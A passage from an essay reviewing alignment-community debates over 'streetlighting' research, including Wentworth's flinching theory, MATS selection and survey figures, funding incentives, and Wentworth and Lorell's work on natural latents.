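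A commenter on the first part of Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, offered a simpler hypothesis. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and drawing attention to the importance of general AI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, the commenter wrote, it isn't clear that anybody made a mistake, because there may have been no better route. This is close to Wentworth's selection model without the blame, and it requires no claims about motive. Ngo does make claims about motive. He says he deliberately gives less weight to people's stated reasons than is usual on LessWrong, and much of his evidence is his own memory of conversations. His case is strongest where the same people defended opposing approaches. He recalls colleagues who argued that language models were a safer path than reinforcement learning, in which a system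 learns by trial and reward. Alignment researchers at all three leading companies then built larger language models and applied reinforcement learning to them.

Ngo asked, in effect, why people who wanted to study methods such as debate spent their time on human feedback first. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that a scientist should try the simple method before the complicated one. If debate seemed to work, a researcher who had skipped human feedback could not tell whether the arguments had helped or only the human labels that came with them. The Anthropic researcher also thinks that progress on alignment will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Commercial value therefore does not show that the research was insincere. But the researcher granted that incentives distort judgement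 here, since people notice the effects of what they do more readily than the effects of holding back, and acknowledged needing to rethink their career if prosaic alignment had on balance made things worse.

### Carol turns away

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because he sees newcomers turn to easy problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who is studying ELK and encounters the problem of sensor tampering. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without trusting the sensors. Within seconds she hits "a blank wall", with no place to start, and turns back to something easier. Wentworth says she turns away by reflex and comes up with reasons afterwards.

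He lists four of them. Carol may add an assumption that makes the problem simpler and say that the problem is impossible without it. She may use one of two familiar arguments for prosaic work, that it makes marginal progress or that near-term AI will help. Most often, he thinks, she never asks whether the work is relevant to superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful. He doesn't think refuting any of these would help, because Carol would find another.

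The first reason on the list is also a standard way to approach hard problems. Kwa replied that researchers simplify hard problems all the time, and George Pólya, the mathematician who wrote the classic guide to problem solving, advised anyone who is stuck to solve an easier related problem first. Kwa thinks much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Wentworth would have to object to the claim that the problem is impossible without the assumption. He says this behaviour was apparently reproduced very reliably in a workshop where participants had to solve levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game, at the first attempt. This is the closest his argument comes to an experiment, and it is suggestive. But an observer can see that the player's assumption was unnecessary because every level of the game has a solution. Carol's assumption can't be checked this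 way because nobody has a solution to alignment to compare with hers.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has friends at several alignment organisations, asked whether the flinch happens. He argued that people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties, so Carol would have had good reason to write hers up. TsviBT answered that it absolutely happens, and that people had been more open about it five years earlier, when they would say more or less aloud that the real problems were too difficult, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI safety.

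But people who say this have looked at the hard problem, judged it too hard and chosen to earn a living. That supports the explanation based on careers and grants, not the one based on flinching. Stein-Perlman accepted that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable, and rejected only the claims of flinching and dishonesty. He and TsviBT also disagreed about the facts. TsviBT suggested that more than 90 per cent of the money goes to people who don't seriously claim that their research would plausibly help with the main problem, but admitted that the figure needed a source. Stein-Perlman said that nearly all the alignment researchers he knows do claim to be working on it, and that about 90 per cent of them are doing work that looks good by that measure. He allowed that academics and newcomers might be different. Another commenter had met between 100 and 200 people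 in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable things, though some of them were beginners who would improve.

Stein-Perlman then objected that if the researchers he knows are turning away from sound arguments, Wentworth should be able to sit down with them and show that their projects are doomed. Stein-Perlman was fairly sure that Wentworth couldn't. TsviBT replied that flinching distorts more than one belief at a time. Suppose someone is attached to the idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed computer, and protects it by refusing to believe that an AI could become vastly more capable than people. They will also see nothing wrong with releasing an AI in stages and recalling it if it misbehaves. The flaw in that plan depends on the possibility they have ruled out, and an argument against one plan leaves the underlying belief in place.

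Wentworth had a different experience. He said people usually protect the belief that their research is valuable, and seldom insist that it will solve alignment. When he explains why a project falls short, they tend to agree and say that it may still be one part of a larger solution, or a step towards something better. He thinks they underestimate how hard it is to design a part for a solution that nobody has described. But he admits that he usually ends the conversation before saying so, because he expects people to take away one idea at most. TsviBT said that about half of their own conversations fit Wentworth's description of how people respond.

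These conversations are weak evidence of a reflex. A person who grants that a project won't solve alignment and still thinks it worthwhile may be rationalising, or may believe that large problems are solved through many partial contributions. Wentworth's theory fits either case, and would also fit a researcher who offered a new defence each time Wentworth refuted the last one. Because the theory treats every defence as a symptom, it is very hard to disprove. One reviewer called this kind of post "armchair psychologizing" about the mental failings of people who disagree with the author. Seth Herd noted that theorists may also flinch, from the thought that AI will arrive too soon for their work to matter. If both sides can make the accusation, we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

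Jozdien thinks flinching is much less common than never considering what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. Jozdien had met extremely smart people, probably very good at hard problems, who had not thought much about which solutions would help. Wentworth's fourth and most common reason seems closer to this than to flinching, since people can't flinch from a problem they have never looked at.

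The best evidence of an actual flinch comes from Ngo, though it concerns powerful people rather than hard problems. He says he used to flinch from the possibility that Altman's claims shouldn't be taken at face value. When he reread a post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate OpenAI. Unlike the example of Carol, who is invented, Ngo's account is first-hand and supported by his vote.

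A researcher's next step would help to distinguish a flinch from a reasoned choice. Someone following Pólya's advice can say what the easier version leaves out, and returns to the original problem after solving the easier one. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike had justified work on human feedback as a first step towards better ways of supervising AI, but Ngo argues that, to a first approximation, the next step "never came". That is too harsh on Irving at least, who was still publishing new theory on debate in 2025.

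Ngo also wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions rest on, and to say so when one of those beliefs turns out to be false. Such a record would help test Wentworth's theory. If Carol's reasons kept changing while her project stayed the same, that would support his theory. If she changed the project when its stated reason failed, as one of his critics says researchers sometimes do, he would be wrong about her.

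## Who to recruit, how to train them, and what to fund

Wentworth wants the field to recruit people who know enough mathematics to start making progress on problems such as sensor tampering. He doesn't expect arguments to change the minds of people like Carol.

Wentworth says that the main way into alignment for several years has been through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. The clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and he thinks most of them lack the technical skill to make progress on the hard problems, so they end up working on easier ones. He would rather recruit people at the level of a physics postdoc.

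### What physicists are supposed to bring

The LessWrong member aysja doubted that alignment is hard in the way physics is. Wentworth answered that physicists do need raw intelligence, but that he had chosen them mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics. In his experience, people usually start on a hard part of alignment by noticing that it resembles a problem from another field and borrowing the tools that worked there. His own work on natural abstraction borrows from the physics of gases. He thinks nothing replaces years of technical study, although people can do most of it alone if they stay motivated. For practice, he recommends working for a while on an interesting unsolved problem, preferably outside AI.

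aysja would look for other traits. People working in a field without a paradigm have to judge for themselves what makes sense, invent new concepts, connect details to the overall structure of a problem and notice when they are confused. They also have to believe that they can do better than everyone who has already tried. Above all, aysja thinks, they must be willing to stay confused for a long time. Einstein took about ten years to get from a first inkling to a theory. One reader found this appealing but was suspicious of wanting it to be true, having never seen promising work from people with these traits who weren't also visibly very clever.

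One person need not have the traits on both lists. Another commenter pointed to the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, a friend of Einstein's who helped him find the geometry for general relativity. If a colleague can supply the mathematics, a field could recruit some people for aysja's traits and others for Wentworth's. AI systems that prove research-level theorems could now do part of Grossmann's job, although someone still has to recognise which mathematics fits the problem.

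### Who enters the field now

Kidd disputed Wentworth's description of the people entering the field, saying that only about 20 per cent of MATS participants were undergraduates. Published figures support him on this point, but they also show that few participants had reached the level Wentworth wants. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that 88 per cent of the 60 people in the summer 2023 programme had at least a bachelor's degree and 13 per cent had a PhD. MATS reported that 10 per cent of the 63 participants in the following winter's programme had a PhD.

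These figures describe people already some way into the field, whereas Wentworth was writing about how people first hear of it. Someone who reaches MATS at twenty-six may have joined a student club at nineteen. Kidd has a physics PhD and once organised a university effective altruism group, so he fits both Wentworth's complaint about recruitment and his proposed remedy.

MATS has since grown and become very selective. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Applicants to its empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, received a score that helped decide who went forward to the mentors. MATS gives the formula:

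score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics makes up 20 per cent of the technical execution score and 7 per cent of the total. MATS also multiplies the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience is adjacent to the projects they want to join, and by 0.60 if it is distant. A physicist with full marks for research would lose 20 points out of 100 if MATS judged that research distant, and 7.5 if it judged it adjacent, which is still more than the 7 points available for mathematics.

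That is a sensible way to find people who can start experiments on language models within ten weeks, and it is nearly the opposite of what Wentworth recommends. But MATS also has a separate theory track. Mentors make the final choice, and those who work on interpretability give considerable weight to mathematics. MATS also invited technical researchers without machine-learning experience to apply for autumn 2026.

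In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd discussed why MATS applicants need, in practice, some tangible research output to get in. Someone who has spent two years failing to solve a hard problem has less to put on the application than someone with a small finished experiment, so Wentworth's selection effect starts before anyone applies for a grant.

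### Have physicists and mathematicians done better?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs a French AI safety centre, told Wentworth that people had already tried something like his remedy without success. Segerie had once recruited for intellect, approaching International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students at the École normale supérieure, a highly selective university in Paris. Most of the people who later succeeded in alignment came from outside this group. They were motivated, had read a lot of LessWrong or belonged to effective altruism, and were willing to share their work online.

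This is good evidence against recruiting for talent alone. It is weaker evidence about Wentworth's proposal, because a brilliant twenty-year-old student hasn't had time to learn the range of applied mathematics that Wentworth cares about.

Segerie's other example, Scott Aaronson, is a better test. Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, spent two years at OpenAI working on AI safety. His best-known project there was a statistical watermark, a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that would let a detector recognise its text. Segerie saw this as streetlighting by a brilliant outsider who had picked a problem that suited the techniques he already knew. Wentworth recommends borrowing familiar tools, but Aaronson's case illustrates the risk that someone with many tools can also find many easy problems to use them on. However, Aaronson is one person, and he worked inside an AI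 company, where Wentworth would expect the surroundings to pull even a good theorist towards tractable work.

The circle around ILIAD offers a more encouraging case. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, used computational mechanics, which studies what an observer must keep track of to predict a process. When a hidden mechanism produces a string of symbols, an ideal predictor keeps a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. For some simple mechanisms, the possible estimates form a fractal when plotted. In 2024 Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on a string from such a mechanism and found the predicted fractal in its internal activity. They knew from the theory what to look for before they examined the network, which is the order of work Wentworth wants. The mechanism was a toy,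 though, and the result doesn't reveal a large model's goals. The work also came out before the ILIAD conference, so it is stronger evidence for recruiting physicists than for the conference.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, agreed that most contributors should have knowledge at PhD level or beyond. She has a background in physics and values such training for teaching people to connect mathematics to the world, but she doesn't think it is necessary. Her programme has room for strong mathematicians who can make progress on fairly concrete problems even if they contribute little to the philosophy. She also wants experiments designed to test theorists' hypotheses or produce the data theorists most need. The transformer experiment fits that description well.

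### Does MATS teach people to streetlight?

A physics PhD student replied to Wentworth's post and asked what to do. The student expected AI to kill everyone, had a record of finishing projects they had started without the right background, and would happily work as an underpaid assistant to someone with large theoretical ambitions. The student's only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded to them like "a great way to end up doing streetlight research".

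TsviBT advised the student not to be influenced too much by the existing field. TsviBT said a physicist should think from scratch about what the problems of minds and AI are, try familiar intellectual tools on them, and talk to other physicists. TsviBT thought MATS would push most people further towards streetlighting.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed, as did Kidd. Shlegeris granted that a MATS project might turn out to be useless. But participants also spend weeks among people who can explain why they chose their problems. They can argue with those people and work on something else afterwards. A physicist who is not yet working on alignment loses little by spending one summer on a poor project.

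The disagreement is about how easily people change direction once they have started. A ten-week project does little harm if it ends there, but if it leads to a paper, a reference and a job offer in the same line of work, the participant has good reasons to continue. MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but the figure doesn't show how many of them changed problems along the way. Of the 123 former participants who answered its 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with better research skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The benefit Shlegeris cites, a better grasp of which problems matter, is not among the leading answers, although the survey may not have offered it as a choice. The respondents chose to take part in the survey and were probably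 more successful than average.

A lot depends on the mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and the groups that take fellows range from Anthropic's alignment team to the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical work. The student could follow both pieces of advice by first working on the problem alone for a few months, then applying only to mentors whose answers to it seem worth learning from.

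### What funders could change

Kwa favours changing incentives, which wouldn't require replacing the people already in the field. One way to do this is to offer longer, unconditional grants. The hypothetical example of 50 newcomers working on hard problems and 50 on easy ones suggests how much such grants might help.

Suppose the funder pays for all three rounds at the start, instead of reviewing everyone after each one, and asks only for one result by the end. With the same odds per round (30 per cent on a hard problem, 70 per cent on an easy one), the chance of at least one result is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66 on a hard problem and 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97 on an easy one. About 33 people on hard problems and 49 on easy ones would pass, so easy work would make up 60 per cent of the field instead of 93 per cent. Because nobody leaves early, the funder would have to pay for 300 person-rounds instead of about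 179, and some of the extra money would support people who would never find anything.

Funders could also back people and let them choose their own problems. One commenter pointed out that if good work shows no results for years, a funder has little to go on when choosing people and little to show its own donors. Evidence from MATS also suggests that choosing people is hard. Depending on the cohort, what applicants submitted explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but, among those admitted, had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, and the analysis recommends giving it less weight or dropping it. The relation is weak partly because admitted applicants differ less from one another than the whole applicant pool does. Still, if MATS can't predict well how someone will do over ten weeks, a funder will find it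 harder to predict ten years, which is a reason to make many small grants to people instead of a few large ones.

If researchers published their failures, people like Alice would have something to show, and others would know which approaches to avoid. A failure is more useful when it comes with an argument for why no method of a certain type can work, because others can build on that argument. There is less to learn from a project that fails for reasons nobody can identify, as Wentworth found with one of his own.

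Another participant, plex, proposed a course on the hard problems, so that newcomers would at least know what they were choosing to leave aside. A course would suit the people Jozdien described, who had never considered what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. It would do less for anyone who turns away from the hard problems by reflex. One pessimist reported explaining the obstacles they consider fatal to tens or hundreds of newcomers, nearly all of whom went on to do work that ran into those obstacles. The newcomers may not have understood, or they may have understood and disagreed. A course could help to tell which if it ended by asking each of them to state the best reply to each obstacle.

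### A community of their own

Wentworth wants his recruits to stay mostly apart from the existing field because he thinks its bad ideas spread easily. Kosoy agrees that theorists need their own organisations, conferences, academic labs and training. She would have them engage with other researchers, but in a community concentrated enough for good theoretical ideas to come together and develop. A supporter of theory, replying to Gietelink Oldenziel, argued that prosaic research is valuable but far less neglected, so one more theorist now adds more than one more experimenter. This is a better argument for funding theory than Wentworth's because people can accept it without believing that most of the field's work is worthless.

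Gietelink Oldenziel helped to organise the ILIAD conference and thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and perhaps crucial. He was flattered that Wentworth praised the conference, but didn't want it drawn into an "alignment culture war". He considers sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important, and he expects alarming demonstrations to influence policy more than long conceptual essays do. He fears that blanket dismissals will make theory harder to promote. Others replied that mainstream ideas win by default, so anyone who thinks they lead to disaster has to attack them.

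Shai, whose comment Gietelink Oldenziel published, worried about how isolation affects researchers. He disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, but thinks critics have to demonstrate something better. He thinks turning an idea into an experiment or a model persuades others and protects researchers from being fooled by their own beautiful philosophy. He warned theorists against becoming a permanent outsider "who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff".

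Kosoy's own account is also a warning, since she says MIRI suffered from being something of an echo chamber and, out of hubris, engaged too little with earlier research. Even Einstein, whom people cite as the model of the solitary thinker, sent more than 14,500 letters and received more than 16,200.

Research on natural abstraction has also benefited from work outside the alignment community. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that between one and ten people work on the subject full-time. Its list of relevant results includes the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, which holds that networks trained on different data, including images and text, increasingly represent the world in similar ways. The four work in mainstream machine learning, and their hypothesis is close to the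 one on which Wentworth's programme depends. Alignment researchers might have been slow to notice it if they had kept to themselves.

### Wentworth's own research as a test

Wentworth has the technical background he wants others to have, works largely outside the AI companies, and chose his problem because he thinks it is a bottleneck. His progress is therefore some evidence of what his remedy would produce, though the sample is very small.

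Wentworth's main result is the natural latent, which he developed with his collaborator David Lorell. For two distant parts of a container of gas, X₁ and X₂, a variable Λ, such as the temperature, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other, and anyone can work out Λ from either part alone.

The conditions guarantee that two minds can translate between their concepts. Suppose one mind uses Λ and another uses a different natural latent, Λ′. The second mind can calculate Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. But the results always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Λ therefore determines Λ′, and by the same reasoning Λ′ determines Λ.

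Soares, a sympathetic critic, reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics in 2023 and objected that a central theorem held only for infinitely many variables. He could not use it to understand a concept such as "window", because "there are only finitely many windows". Wentworth says that natural latents largely solved the related problem of approximation, so the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. This is real progress on Soares's objection.

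Applying the theory has gone worse. Wentworth and Lorell spent three or four months trying to build an image editor that would find natural latents inside an image-generating network and let users change them, for example by moving one person's head. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". At the end of 2024 he put the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50 per cent and estimated that he and Lorell would need to be three or four times as productive to be roughly on track.

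In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth described natural latents as perhaps the only rigorous foothold anyone has on the core problem, and said he and Lorell were looking for the next one but didn't know what it would be. The theory helps identify which quantities should appear in a high-level description of a system, such as the temperature of a gas or the voltage in a circuit. It doesn't supply the laws that connect them or explain how a mind should represent them. Wentworth would also like to work from the other direction, by training different networks on data from the physical world and looking for structures they share, but he says researchers understand that approach even less.

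Readers of the update criticised the programme. One said that Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, and that natural latents lump together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree". Another thought thousands of people had contributed as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts, and compared seeking a formula for good concepts to seeking one for a strong economy. The first critic replied that this underrated Wentworth, whom they ranked third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

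The commenter's more technical objection was that singular learning theory, which Wentworth considers a probable foundation for the work on networks, in its basic form describes an idealised learner that weighs up every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves from one setting to another nearby. If a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place, the time needed to find it is roughly proportional to e^(1000c), where c is a constant that depends on the training method, and in practice training will never find it. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces, the largest with 50 parts, the time is roughly proportional to e^(50c). What a network learns would then depend heavily on whether there is a gradual route to it. The commenter had not worked this out rigorously, but if it is right, the theory lacks something important as a foundation.

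A critic and a defender of Wentworth's plan also argued at length about whether anyone could redirect a mind by editing its goal, as the plan requires. The critic imagined someone alone on an island for 50 years with plenty to eat, and asked what change to the person's brain on the first day would keep them working on one hard mathematical problem. The critic argued that the islander would eventually wonder why they were doing this, and that an editor couldn't simply remove the habit of questioning because the islander needs it to solve the problem. The defender replied that people can plan quite well for goals they don't have, which suggests that the planning machinery is separate from the goals and that someone could direct it at a different goal. The critic accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for decades, although after several hours' thought they became somewhat more hopeful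 about well-defined research problems.

A new theorem and a clear list of what is missing are respectable work for two people, but the pace is slow for the deadline Wentworth expects. Late in 2024 he thought that if the excitement about the new reasoning models was justified, AI might be able to improve itself within two or three years. In that case, he wrote, any good outcome would probably depend on handing much of alignment research to AI, and the main limit would be people's understanding of how to align it. Nobody can turn an undergraduate into a physics postdoc in that time, so his remedy would have to rely on people who already have the training. Their work would also come to include distinguishing real progress from plausible rubbish once AI systems produce most of the research. That is partly why, in the 2025 update, he still plans to concentrate on foundations until very late.
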